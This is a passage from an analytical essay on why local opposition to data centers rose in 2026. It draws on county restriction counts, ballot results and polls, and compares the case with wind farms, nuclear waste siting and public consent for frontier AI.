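Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 603 restrictions that local governments in 445 American counties had adopted by October 2026. They adopted 534 of them in 2026, 58 in 2025 and only 11 in earlier years. About one county in seven has, or has had, a restriction in force somewhere within it. These totals are approximate, because 234 of the inventory's records are flagged for further checking and the systematic search ran only from May to July 2026. Two states, New York and Texas, had also paused permits for large data centers by the summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

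Restricting data centers does not always mean rejecting them. The city council of Birmingham, Alabama, held a public hearing on March 3, 2026 and then voted unanimously to stop taking applications for very large data centers for 180 days, so that it could set conditions with public input. It let two projects that were already seeking permits continue, so the decision satisfied residents who wanted a say in future projects but not anyone who wanted to stop those two.

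It is also unclear how much building the restrictions have prevented. By October, developers had started work on 16% of the projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, and on 47% of other projects. But most of the restricted projects were new, so their developers had little time to begin. When Miklian compared projects of similar size announced in the same month, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

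The votes of November 3, 2026 gave a clearer result. Miklian found 42 ballot questions about data centers in 39 places across eight states, and the side that wanted to restrict or reject data centers won every one, with 60% to 88% of the vote. The paper's abstract describes voters as rejecting all 42 proposals, which is slightly misleading because they passed the 29 that proposed restrictions.

| What the question proposed | Binding | Advisory | Result |
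|---|---|---|---|
| Bans, pauses or conditions on developers | 26 | 3 | All passed |
| Permission or support for development | 6 | 7 | All failed |

*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Miklian counted 42 measures in fewer states, so the two lists must differ by more than Harwood. CNBC may have treated the four rezoning questions in Wilmington, Ohio, as one measure and included one measure in each of two states that Miklian left out, but this is only a guess. By either count, the industry lost at least 40 times.

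Opposition crossed party lines. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to 2024 presidential election results, 29 had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, 80% voted for the restrictive side. But these places don't represent the country, because questions about data centers tend to reach the ballot where people have already organized a campaign. The median vote for the restrictive side was 77%, while national polls from the summer found that 61% to 65% opposed a local data center.

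Opponents are also much more willing to act than supporters. In a poll of 1,000 adults in May, 40% said they would consider signing a petition against a local data center, and fewer than one in ten said they would do anything to support one, according to Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026). Many who would consider signing may never do so, but local councils will probably still hear mostly from opponents.

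### Secrecy and late notice

Opponents' complaint about the process is that officials and developers settle the important matters before residents hear about them. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal details of a project, sometimes even the company's name, during negotiations. One study of 31 localities in Virginia found that officials in 25 had signed such agreements. Companies have a commercial reason to want them, since a farmer who learns that a technology giant needs her field can demand a higher price. But the negotiations also cover tax breaks, electricity and zoning, and residents may have views on those.

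Residents of Waterloo, Iowa, learned that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. They pressed for a pause on new data centers, and the council adopted one. By Leventhal's criteria, their complaint is about representation, and it would remain even if the deal benefited the city. Where officials have promised to keep a project secret, ethicality is also an issue, because a council member who is asked about it can't answer honestly.

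Late notice also has a practical effect, because once a developer holds land and permits, residents can usually argue only about the terms. Miklian found that counties were most likely to adopt a first restriction in the month a project was announced or in the next five months. Local news helps residents hear in time. By the month a project first appeared in the records, journalists had reported on it in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets, compared with 40% of counties with fewer. In the 15 counties where reporters gave the date of an upcoming hearing or vote, the median notice was 12 days.

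Miklian's figures don't show more restrictions where projects were kept secret, as one might expect if secrecy caused much of the opposition. Residents had already taken some action by the announcement month in 22 of 95 counties with early news coverage, and in only 9 of 96 without it. Over the next five months, the two groups adopted restrictions at about the same rate. Secrecy may therefore delay opposition, which is one reason a developer might want it, and then make people angrier when the news comes out. The comparison is a weak test, though, because journalists often write about a project after residents have begun to protest. A better test would compare counties where officials signed nondisclosure agreements with similar counties where they did not.

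Microsoft decided in March 2026 to stop using these agreements, presumably because it thought the loss of goodwill outweighed the benefits. Opposition kept rising in the following months, but a change by one company could hardly have reversed a national trend.

People who oppose data centers online often complain about how decisions are made. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts into for, against and neutral, then grouped the opposing arguments by topic. Use of water, power and other resources made up 42.8% of these arguments, and contested siting decisions and secrecy made up 34.2%.

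The general public seems to care less about how officials make decisions on data centers. In March, Gallup asked Americans who opposed AI data centers in their area for their reasons. Half mentioned the effect on local resources, 22% quality of life, 20% their own living costs and 16% pollution, according to The Washington Times (2026). None of the reasons the newspaper listed was about secrecy or consultation. In a June survey of more than 3,200 adults, the words opponents used most often in their explanations were "water", "resources" and "environment", according to the University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). The researchers also asked people how much five factors had influenced them, but how officials made the decision was not one of the five.

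The most likely explanation for the difference is that Reddit users who post about data centers are often following a particular dispute, while most people in a national poll are imagining one. Similarly, permission to use training data mattered more to British authors than to Australians in focus groups.

### Potters Bar

*Responsible Data-Centre Siting* (Peeroo and Wolf, 2026) is a detailed study of people close to a data center dispute in Potters Bar, a commuter town of about 22,500 people north of London. In January 2025 the borough council gave outline permission for a center of up to 187,000 square meters on farmland in the Green Belt, an area around London where planning rules restrict building. Peeroo and Wolf commissioned a telephone survey of 204 adults in the town in June 2026 and held 18 long interviews with residents, experts and others.

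In the survey, 62% opposed the data center and 8% supported it. When asked how far decision-makers and developers took their views into consideration, 80% answered "not very much" or "not at all", including 61% who chose "not at all".

The interviews show why. The council sent 775 letters, but some people learned of the plan from neighbors or social media. Official documents placed the site in South Mimms, so some residents thought the plan concerned the motorway services there. The developers held their first public event in a nearby village at short notice, and nobody there could answer technical questions. Parents at the school opposite the site sent in questions but still had no answers months later, when the developers sold the site to the American company Equinix. A resident who asked the council for documents under freedom of information law said replies could take months and sometimes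 came after the decision.

The council did follow a procedure. Residents could write objections, and a few could speak to the planning committee. But they complained that nothing they said could change the site or the size of the building, and one called the consultation "a box-ticking exercise". MacCoun warned that an authority might please people with a hearing that changes nothing, but many residents in Potters Bar noticed that they had no influence on these decisions.

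People who distrusted the process then began to distrust the evidence too. The council recorded 500 comments in support of the application and 924 against, a far higher share of support than the survey later found. Campaigners asked where the supporters lived, and one recalled learning, after a long effort, that only about 124 of some 486 lived within ten miles. Anyone in the country may comment on a planning application, so this doesn't prove impropriety, but the difficulty of getting an answer made people more suspicious.

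This is good evidence that process grievances are common in one town, but it doesn't show that they caused the opposition. Peeroo and Wolf report how many people opposed the data center and how many felt ignored, but not how many did both. If every opponent felt ignored, the two were strongly linked. But the same totals are possible if everyone who was not opposed felt ignored and only about two-thirds of opponents did, which would make opponents less likely than others to feel ignored. The researchers could work out the overlap from the answers they already have, although with 204 people the result would be rough.

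Even a strong link between perceived fairness and support would not show which caused the other. The survey took place 17 months after the council approved the project, so most people were judging a process that had already produced a decision they opposed. In Sweden, Esaiasson and colleagues found that people who dislike a decision think less of how it was made.

National polls raise another doubt, because people evidently don't need to have been badly treated to oppose data centers at about the rate seen in Potters Bar. In the American survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% opposed new data centers in their area, almost the same share as in Potters Bar, although most of these opponents had presumably never dealt with a developer. The comparison is loose, since the countries and the questions differ and British people may be milder in general.

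The study also cannot rule out that ordinary local harms explain the opposition. Among residents who had concerns, 65% put the loss of green space, landscape or wildlife among their top three, and 45% named traffic or disruption from construction. The concerns that Peeroo and Wolf report are all about effects, so nobody could rank poor consultation against them. One resident expected to lose a view of the sunset, and even a perfect consultation would not have prevented that.

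Dislike of AI seems to explain less of the opposition, at least among those interviewed. A few were skeptical of AI in general, but many accepted that the country needs data centers and asked why this one had to be so large and so close to a school.

### Ordinary costs

People may simply dislike data centers for the reasons they dislike other large industrial buildings. A November 2025 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, designed by researchers at Harvard and MIT, supports this view. The Salata Institute, Harvard's climate institute, describes the results in *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Respondents said how far they would support or oppose four kinds of facility in their area, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants (0.37) and car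 factories (0.57). Online retailers' warehouses scored highest, at 0.61.

Two-thirds of respondents thought a data center would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds also expected long-term jobs. When the researchers accounted for all of these beliefs together, the best predictor of support was whether people thought a data center would improve or worsen the quality of life in their community. It was nearly three times as strong a predictor as any other belief. People who expected electricity prices to fall were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data center than people who expected them to rise, but that link was about half as strong after the researchers accounted for the other beliefs.

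However, answers about "quality of life" are hard to interpret. People who oppose a data center for any reason will probably say it would make their town a worse place to live, so their answers may restate their opposition more than explain it. They might be thinking of noise, a council that kept secrets from them, or AI taking their jobs. The poll had no questions about the process or AI, so it can't rule out either as a cause. It does show that in November 2025 Americans did not yet single out data centers for hostility.

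That finding is now out of date. In an August 2026 poll of 2,007 adults, 26% supported data centers and 46% opposed them, making them the least popular of ten kinds of development (ITIF, *Data centers are Americans least favored form of development*, 2026). ITIF is a Washington think tank that wants more data centers built. The pollster, Public First, interpreted the opposition as concern about AI in general.

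People can also be wrong about the harms. Garimella (2026), a researcher who has studied the subject for about a year, argues in the essay *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that through 2024 data centers did not raise electricity bills, and in some places lowered them. In Potters Bar, a third of the residents with concerns mentioned water use, although the application indicated that the building would probably use a cooling system that needs little water. Some interviewees had never heard this, and others knew it but doubted that the company would keep to the plan.

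The last group shows why it is hard to separate concern about a data center's effects from distrust of its developer. If a developer promises a dry cooling system, a resident who doesn't believe the promise will still expect a water shortage. Asked for a reason by a pollster, that resident would say "water", and the pollster would record a concern about resources rather than distrust. Some of the people who cited local resources to Gallup may have been expressing distrust.

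### A judgment on AI?

Another possibility is that people who oppose a data center are really objecting to AI. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia experiment that tried to test this. The researchers asked 809 American adults how they would feel if a company built a facility within 10 miles of their home, randomly assigning each person a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill.

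People opposed data centers more than nuclear power plants but less than landfills, and they liked warehouses most. They expected data centers to benefit their town less than any of the other facilities would, but to benefit the country almost as much as a nuclear plant. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. In written comments, one in three people considering a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those considering a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those who did were skeptical.

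The researchers also asked how opportunistic the company behind the facility seemed, for example whether it would break promises, alter facts or hurt the community to get ahead. Data center developers were rated the most opportunistic. Overall, the researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of a landfill, a warehouse or a nuclear plant, but judge the AI industry when they consider a data center, according to the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026).

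Random assignment shows that the kind of facility changes people's reactions. Americans don't oppose every large building nearby, since they were fairly happy with warehouses. But the experiment can't show which features of a facility matter, because it compared only four facilities that differ in many ways at once. A warehouse and a data center both bring large technology companies to mind, as Cole points out, but they differ in jobs, water and power use, familiarity and connection with AI. With only about 200 people for each facility, chance could also easily produce a gap of several percentage points between data centers and nuclear plants.

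Some of the results fit the ordinary-cost explanation better than the researchers' own. People's willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether they expected it to benefit their town, which is a judgment about the building. The opportunism ratings are ambiguous. Breaking promises and altering facts are failures of ethicality, so a low rating might reflect stories about secret deals. It might also reflect dislike of AI companies, or resentment at a business that takes land and offers few jobs, which is the link Cole draws.

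A cleaner experiment would describe the same data center to everyone and vary only what its computers are used for. One Potters Bar resident distinguished between keeping patients' records and running a chatbot "used for fun". If people accepted the data center for patients' records but rejected it for the chatbot, their objection would be to AI.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, polled 1,007 likely voters. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% would keep out a data center that came with no rules specific to AI, but only 38% would do so if it came with AI safety guardrails. Safety rules for AI models don't reduce a building's noise or water use, so local harms like these can't explain the drop unless voters took "guardrails" to include protections for the neighborhood. The wording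 probably exaggerates the difference, because hardly anyone prefers a project with no guardrails once a pollster has mentioned them. The poll also can't distinguish people who fear AI from people who want somebody to hold the companies to account.

### Opposition rose while views of AI stayed the same

Local opposition to data centers rose in 2026 while opinion of AI stayed about the same, which suggests that growing dislike of AI did not cause the rise. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about both in February and March, and again from June 16 to July 19, when it surveyed 1,320 adults. Between the two surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly went from 42% to 39%, a difference too small to count as a change, and the share who thought the government had done too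 little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%.

So growing hostility to AI can't explain the increase in opposition, but existing hostility could, if more people came to connect data centers with AI. Suppose that 40% of people expect AI to do harm, in both spring and summer. In spring, 60% of this group and 42% of everyone else oppose a local data center, so overall opposition is 49%. By summer, the first group has heard that AI runs in data centers, and 85% of them are opposed, compared with 45% of everyone else. Overall opposition is now 61%, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Annenberg's researchers could check for this by comparing how strongly views of AI and views of data centers were correlated in each survey.

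A second result from the summer survey counts against a very strong link between attitudes to AI and opposition to data centers, but it doesn't exclude a moderate one. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 29% expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of those who had not used it at all. Yet the two groups opposed local data centers at similar rates, 60% and 64%. Under the invented summer figures above, the gap in opposition should have been about 10 points. The survey included roughly 450 heavy users and 280 nonusers, so sampling error alone means that opposition among nonusers could be anywhere from about 3 points lower than among heavy users to 11 points higher.

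Use of AI is also an imperfect measure of attitudes to the industry. A student can rely on a chatbot every day and still think its maker is dishonest. Adults under 30 were the most opposed to local data centers, at 70%, although young people are usually keener on new technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center didn't report how opposition varied with trust in AI companies, which would bear more directly on the University of Virginia's conclusion. *Texans' Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) does link the two attitudes, using a June 2026 Texas poll, but shows only a correlation.

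The rise in opposition and the figures on use provide little evidence about process. Opposition may have grown because more people heard about secret deals or because more people heard how much water and electricity data centers consume, and Annenberg's questions don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Places with no project

Miklian's county data offer a different kind of test, because 256 of the 445 counties with a data center restriction had no project on record. Only 147 certainly had one by the time they adopted their first restriction. Counties with a recorded project were more likely to have adopted a restriction (27%, compared with 10% of counties without one), but counties without one are so much more numerous that they make up most of the 445.

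In those 256 counties, no developer is known to have ignored residents, so mistreatment by a local developer can't be the main reason for the restrictions there. Developers may have negotiated secretly in some of these counties under nondisclosure agreements, leaving no record. But the first recorded project came after the restriction in only nine of the 445 counties, and developers are unlikely to have been working secretly in most of the others.

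The restrictions could still be a response to unfairness elsewhere. Campaign groups work in several counties and carry stories from one to the next. Miklian found that in the three months after a county adopted a restriction, neighboring counties where the same group was active adopted their own far more often than usual. The estimate rests on only five cases and is compatible with no effect. Even if the pattern is real, it would be hard to interpret, because a group that warns a neighboring county about secret deals will also warn it about noise, water and electricity bills.

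Ordinary caution explains many of these restrictions just as well. A council that has no rules on data centers may want to write some before a developer arrives, as it would for any new kind of building. Among projects that faced an early restriction, developers had started construction on only one of the 39 in counties with no recorded earlier protest, compared with 17 of the 71 in counties with one. Officials who act before a dispute begins may therefore have more effect than those who respond to angry residents, although most of these projects are too recent to be sure.

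National polls suggest something similar, but a widely repeated version of this evidence is misleading. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reported a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, which found that 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one. That would suggest distance doesn't matter only if about 8% of all Americans live near one. If 4% of all Americans did, people who live near data centers would be overrepresented among opponents.

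Garimella thinks people who live far from any site oppose data centers because doing so gives them leverage. Large technology companies need land, zoning and permits, and for the first time in twenty years ordinary people control something the companies can't do without. On this view, some people oppose data centers because a local vote is the only decision about AI they have a say in. This would connect the opposition to the complaint that nobody asked the public before building powerful AI, and it fits the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters are less opposed to a data center when it comes with safety rules. But Garimella offers this as an interpretation, and pollsters haven't yet asked opponents whether they would feel differently if they had a say over AI in another way. If Garimella is right, some people at planning hearings have a complaint the committee can't settle, and better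 answers about noise and water won't satisfy them.

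## What do wind farms and nuclear waste sites show?

People who think a wind farm's developer was open with them tend to like the wind farm more. Countries that let towns refuse a nuclear waste site have made more progress toward building one than the United States, where Congress chose the site. Both findings favor a fair process, but neither shows that it changes many minds. Neighbors may remember the planning favorably because they like the turbines, and a right to refuse may work mainly by keeping sites out of towns that object.

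### Wind farm neighbors

Most research on local disputes begins, as in Potters Bar, with a place where people are already angry. *Reconsidering barriers to wind power projects* (Firestone, Hoen and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by using a random sample of American homes within 8 kilometers of a large wind turbine. The survey received 1,705 replies in 2016. The sample was drawn from homes around 604 wind projects, but respondents lived near only about 250 of them (Firestone and Hoen, *Planning Process Fairness and Attitudes*, 2017).

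The fairness analysis focuses on about 900 people who had moved in and known of the plan before construction. Of these, 48% agreed that the developer had been open and transparent, 35% that the community had a say in the planning, and 23% that it could influence the outcome, such as the number of turbines. Only 13% thought they had a say themselves. About 41% called the process moderately or very fair, and 22% called it slightly fair or not fair at all.

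Firestone and colleagues then estimated how strongly each opinion predicted a person's rating of the whole process, from 0 to 8, and their attitude to the wind farm, from 1 to 5. They adjusted for distance, compensation, general opinion of wind power and many other factors. The table shows the difference in each outcome associated with one step up the five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The last column also adjusts for the sound, visibility and look of the turbines.

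| Opinion | Fairness rating | Attitude to the wind farm | Attitude, adjusted for sound and landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer was open and transparent | 0.955 | 0.121 | 0.098 |
| The community could influence the outcome | 0.351 | 0.087 | 0.107 |
| The community had a say | 0.205 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| I had a say | 0.204 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| The process was fair (per point of the rating) | | 0.251 | 0.137 |

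Openness predicted the fairness rating better than the other three opinions combined. A resident who strongly agreed that the developer was open rated the process nearly four points fairer than a similar resident who strongly disagreed.

Firestone and colleagues did not explore what residents meant by an open developer, so we can only guess why openness mattered most. Few people take part in planning (17% had attended a meeting and under 4% had spoken at one), but anyone can notice whether a company announces its plans and answers questions. Openness may also be the kind of clue Lind and van den Bos had in mind, since residents can't check a forecast of turbine noise themselves. Or "open and transparent" may simply mean much the same as "fair" to most people, which would make the two answers correlate.

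Residents judged a planning process largely by the behavior of a private company, even though officials normally run such processes. People may similarly judge a government's handling of AI by the conduct of AI companies, although Firestone and colleagues report no separate rating of the officials.

After the adjustment for sound and landscape, the gap in attitude toward the wind farm between people who gave the process the lowest and highest fairness ratings fell from about 2 points to 1.1. The links between attitude and both openness and influence hardly changed.

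In *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors*, Hoen, Firestone and colleagues analyzed the same survey but included newcomers, and also adjusted for opinions about wind power, property values and climate change. The gap between people who found the process "very fair" and those who found it "not at all fair" fell from 2.3 points to 0.9.

Even the smaller figures could be too low. Firestone and colleagues cite research in which people who had no voice in a project found the finished turbines more annoying. If resentment makes a noise sound worse, adjusting for annoyance removes part of the process's effect. Adjusting for fear causes the same problem in surveys about AI regulation.

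### Which came first?

The figures could also be too high, because people who like a result tend to think better of the process, as the Swedish experiments found. Even if every developer behaved identically, residents who support wind power might remember the meetings as fairer than opponents do. A single survey would then show a link between perceived fairness and support, just as it would if some developers had been honest and others secretive.

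The timing makes this explanation quite believable. The average turbine in the survey dated from 2010, so people were recalling a process from six or more years earlier, after living with the result. The researchers also asked residents how they had felt before construction. The average attitude had barely changed since then, but the share with a very negative attitude had risen from 2% to 7%, while the neutral share had fallen from 41% to 28%. When asked directly, 20% said the planning process had made them more positive about the project and 13% said more negative. "Much more negative" (7.6%) was more common than "much more positive" (4.3%), which fits the idea that a bad process damages attitudes more than a good one improves them. But all of these answers depend on memory, and people tend to adjust their memories to match their present opinions.

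The survey also covers only completed wind farms, so it omits any project that local opposition stopped. Some people who hated the turbines may have moved away, and people who arrived after construction began liked them more than earlier residents did (an average of 3.90, against 3.55).

One partial test would compare people near the same wind farm. They all had the same developer, so if those who like wind power rate the process as much fairer than their neighbors do, most of the difference probably comes from their opinions rather than the developer's conduct. The survey averaged about seven replies per project, which is too few for this test. Hoen and colleagues ask for experiments and for studies that follow people over time. A good study would do both by persuading developers to publish their forecasts early at a random half of their proposed sites, and questioning residents before the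 announcement, after the decision and again once the turbines are running.

### Yucca Mountain

Nuclear waste is a cruder comparison, but governments have tried very different procedures for choosing sites. In 1982 the US Congress passed a law under which the Department of Energy would compare several places for burying spent fuel from power plants. One repository was expected in the West and another in the East. In 1986 the department narrowed the western list to sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington State, and shelved the search in the East, where it had met fierce protest. In December 1987 Congress dropped Texas and Washington and ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

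Nevada had four members of Congress and no nuclear power plant. Its residents called the law the "Screw Nevada bill". By Leventhal's criteria, Congress failed on consistency, because it changed the rules halfway through, and arguably on bias suppression, because states with more votes escaped. The law let the state object but let Congress overrule it, which it did in 2002. The department applied for a license in 2008, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress then stopped funding the project. The government has paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to start collecting spent fuel in 1998, as it had promised, and the fuel is still at the plants. In Western Confluence's *Principles for siting a nuclear waste repository*, a researcher who worked with states, tribes and local groups on the problem concludes that the main obstacle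 is social and political acceptability.

Several factors besides an unfair process helped defeat the Yucca Mountain repository. Nevadans worried about accidents and tourism, and scientists disagreed about how water moves through the rock. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who opposed the project, led the Senate from 2007 to 2015. The county that contains the mountain supported the repository, so the refusal came from the state rather than the immediate neighborhood.

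### Towns that could refuse

Sweden also started badly, with protests when its nuclear waste company, SKB, drilled test holes around the country in the 1980s. In 1992 SKB wrote to every municipality to ask for volunteers. Two small northern towns, Storuman and Malå, allowed preliminary studies, then voted against going further in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left both. It turned mainly to municipalities that had a nuclear plant or were near one. Two of these, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, agreed to detailed drilling. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, because the rock was better. The municipal council voted yes in 2020, the government approved the repository in 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

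In the 1990s, the Finnish waste company Posiva studied four municipalities in detail. The law required the host municipality to agree. The council of Eurajoki, which has reactors on the island of Olkiluoto, voted 20 to 7 in favor in January 2000, and Parliament ratified the decision in 2001 by 159 votes to 3. Posiva got its construction license in 2015.

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the power companies fund, invited communities to come forward in 2010, and 22 did. By 2020 it had narrowed them to two areas of Ontario. In 2024 the municipality of South Bruce, close to a large nuclear plant, voted yes by 51% to 49%. In Ignace, a small town in the northwest with no nuclear industry, 77% of people who answered a local poll were in favor. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the northwestern site, also voted to go ahead. In November 2024 the organization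 chose that site.

| Site | How the place was chosen | Who could refuse | Nuclear industry there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, United States | Act of Congress, 1987 | The state, but Congress could overrule it | Weapons test site | No repository |
| Forsmark, Sweden | Call for volunteers, 1992 | The municipality, with a narrow exception | Reactors since 1980 | Under construction |
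| Olkiluoto, Finland | Study of four municipalities | The municipality | Reactors since the late 1970s | Construction license in 2015 |
| Northwestern Ontario, Canada | Call for volunteers, 2010 | The town and the First Nation | None | Site chosen in 2024 |

The countries that let towns refuse have done better, but they differed from the United States in other ways. Forsmark and Olkiluoto already had reactors, so many families there earned their living from the industry, knew people who worked in it and lived near stored spent fuel. To them, a repository meant more work of a familiar kind. Ignace is the best evidence that a town without a nuclear plant can accept a repository, although it has lost mining and railway jobs and so has its own reasons to want a large employer.

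Money was also part of each arrangement. Ignace negotiated payments of about C$170 million over 80 years. In Sweden, SKB and its owners promised the two finalists up to 2 billion kronor (very roughly $250 million at the time) in local investment, with three-quarters of it for the municipality that did not get the repository. This split made it harder to call the money a bribe for accepting the waste. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Partnering for Long-term Management of Radioactive Waste* (2020) describes successful partnerships as a balance of compensation, local control and development opportunities, so towns usually get influence and benefits together. We can't separate their effects by comparing four countries.

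There is also reason to doubt that the process persuaded opponents. Storuman and Malå received much the same invitation as Östhammar but voted no. The Swedish procedure may have succeeded by moving on from places that objected until it reached places that did not, without changing many opinions. That would fit the experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, in which procedure had little effect on people who disliked the result. Even if so, the right to refuse is still valuable because it spares unwilling towns and lets willing ones negotiate without feeling trapped.

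Voters in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden twice rejected a nuclear waste repository at Wellenberg, in 1995 and 2002. Switzerland then passed a law that removed the cantons' veto and left any final objection to a national vote. In 2022 Nagra, the Swiss waste company, proposed a different site, Nördlich Lägern, near the German border. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports a 2023 survey that Nagra paid for. A majority accepted the site, although 73% of local residents expected tensions among the people affected. If a majority also accepts the site in an actual vote, a local veto will seem less essential than the Swedish and Finnish cases suggest.

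### Paying people to accept

Wellenberg is also the setting of the best-known study of how money affects people's willingness to host nuclear waste. In 1993, shortly before a referendum, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of the area. Interviewers first asked whether people would accept the repository in their community, then asked again, adding that parliament had decided to compensate every resident with between $2,175 and $6,525 per year. Acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who refused, only one person changed their mind.

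The offer roughly halved acceptance, but its effect was smaller in a second survey of 206 people. Acceptance there fell by one-third, from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee call this motivation crowding-out. A resident may accept the site as a civic duty because the waste has to go somewhere, but an offer of money turns hosting it into a deal, and she then asks whether the deal is good enough. Another possible explanation is that the payment alarms people, who reason that nobody would offer so much for something safe. But when Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, few respondents said they saw a connection between the payment and the risk.

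The design probably exaggerated the effect. The same people answered both questions, one right after the other, so someone who had just said yes out of duty may have felt insulted by the offer of money. A stricter test would put the two questions to different people, as Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018) did in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?* They asked 6,568 German households to imagine a referendum on new power lines in their neighborhood. With no payment on offer, 66.8% voted in favor, compared with 62.6% of those offered €100, €250 or €500 a year for their own household. Offering the community the same sums per household for nature conservation made no statistically significant difference.

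The effect is in the same direction as in Switzerland, but it is about a sixth of the size and is no longer statistically significant when city dwellers are left out. Power lines are much less frightening than nuclear waste, which may explain part of the gap. Of the people who voted no after an offer, 37% said they had taken it as a bad sign. They make up about 13% of everyone who got an offer, but the drop was only four points, so most of them would presumably have voted no anyway.

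Other research finds that payments can increase acceptance. Simora and colleagues cite a study by Cohen and colleagues (2016) in which payments to the community slightly raised acceptance in most European Union countries, though not in Germany. For nuclear waste, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2024), in *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, used a randomized choice experiment to test a local referendum combined with payments to residents, and conclude that this combination could solve the problem of finding a site. An earlier version of the paper describes part of the opposition as free riding, meaning that people want nuclear power but not its waste, and reports that payments reduced this opposition.

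Wolfenschiessen, the town where the Wellenberg repository would have stood, did vote to accept it in 1994, with a large annual payment to the municipality on offer, but the rest of the canton blocked it. What people tell an interviewer about a surprise offer may therefore be a poor guide to how they vote after a year of bargaining. I think this evidence shows only that a sudden payment to individuals can backfire, while a payment that a community has negotiated for itself usually doesn't.

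### Who could refuse an AI model?

The lessons about sites apply fairly directly to data centers, including the warning about payments, because data centers have neighbors. A frontier model is different because no particular group of people lives next to it. Even with a physical site, it can be hard to say who the neighbors are. Eagle Lake First Nation went to court after the Canadian decision, arguing that the site is also on its territory and that the organization should have sought its consent. A model that hundreds of millions of people use could also affect people who never use it, so a complete list of its neighbors would have to include everyone.

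Refusing frontier AI would also achieve less than refusing a waste site. Malå's no vote kept the repository out. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country for about four weeks in 2023, but a national block can't protect Italians from, for example, a cyberattack that someone abroad carries out with a model's help. A country that refuses may therefore lose most of the benefits while still facing much of the risk.

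SKB's freedom to keep looking until it found a willing town probably helped Sweden most. A government that sets rules for frontier AI can't pass over the people who object. It needs acceptance from the equivalent of Storuman, which refused, as well as Östhammar, which agreed, and that is harder than anything a waste company has managed.

Spent fuel also differs from a more powerful AI model in that it already exists, so a town that wanted to be responsible could agree that somebody had to take it. The civic duty that moved half of the Swiss respondents has no obvious counterpart in AI, because nobody has to build the model.

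Some features of the better processes don't depend on geography. SKB and the Canadian organization worked in stages, so a town could agree to a study without agreeing to a repository. A regulator could similarly decide, before a company trains a model, which test results would stop its release, and then keep to that decision. Congress, by contrast, rewrote its procedure in 1987 after the candidate sites were known. Openness carries over best, because people can notice whether a company answers questions without living near it or attending a meeting. In the wind survey, openness counted for more than having a say, which is fortunate because very few people will ever have a personal say over a frontier model. But if people call companies open partly because they already like them, an AI company that publishes more will gain less than the survey suggests.

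## What do genetically modified crops and health records show?

A technology or data program can fail because of the way companies or officials introduced it, even if it would have done some good. Opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops has kept them out of most European fields for almost thirty years, and a plan to collect patients' records in England collapsed in 2016. Both cases are closer to frontier AI than a wind farm is, because a food ingredient or a national database doesn't mainly affect the people who live near it. Distrust of GM food spread to the government that regulated it, while patients who objected to the use of their records seem to have kept trusting their doctors.

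### Soybeans without labels

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a paste made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary paste, and it sold well. That autumn, American exporters shipped soybeans to Europe that included a new GM variety from Monsanto. The European Union had approved the variety, but the exporters declined to keep it separate from the ordinary crop. Since many processed foods contain soy, shoppers could no longer be sure of avoiding GM food.

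The same shoppers who bought the paste had reason to resent the soybeans, which suggests that they minded the lack of choice more than the technology. But the paste also saved shoppers money, while the soybeans mainly helped farmers and Monsanto. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* (2025) notes that the first GM foods in Europe benefited manufacturers more than consumers, which added to public mistrust. So the complaint about the soybeans was partly about who benefited, as well as the lack of choice.

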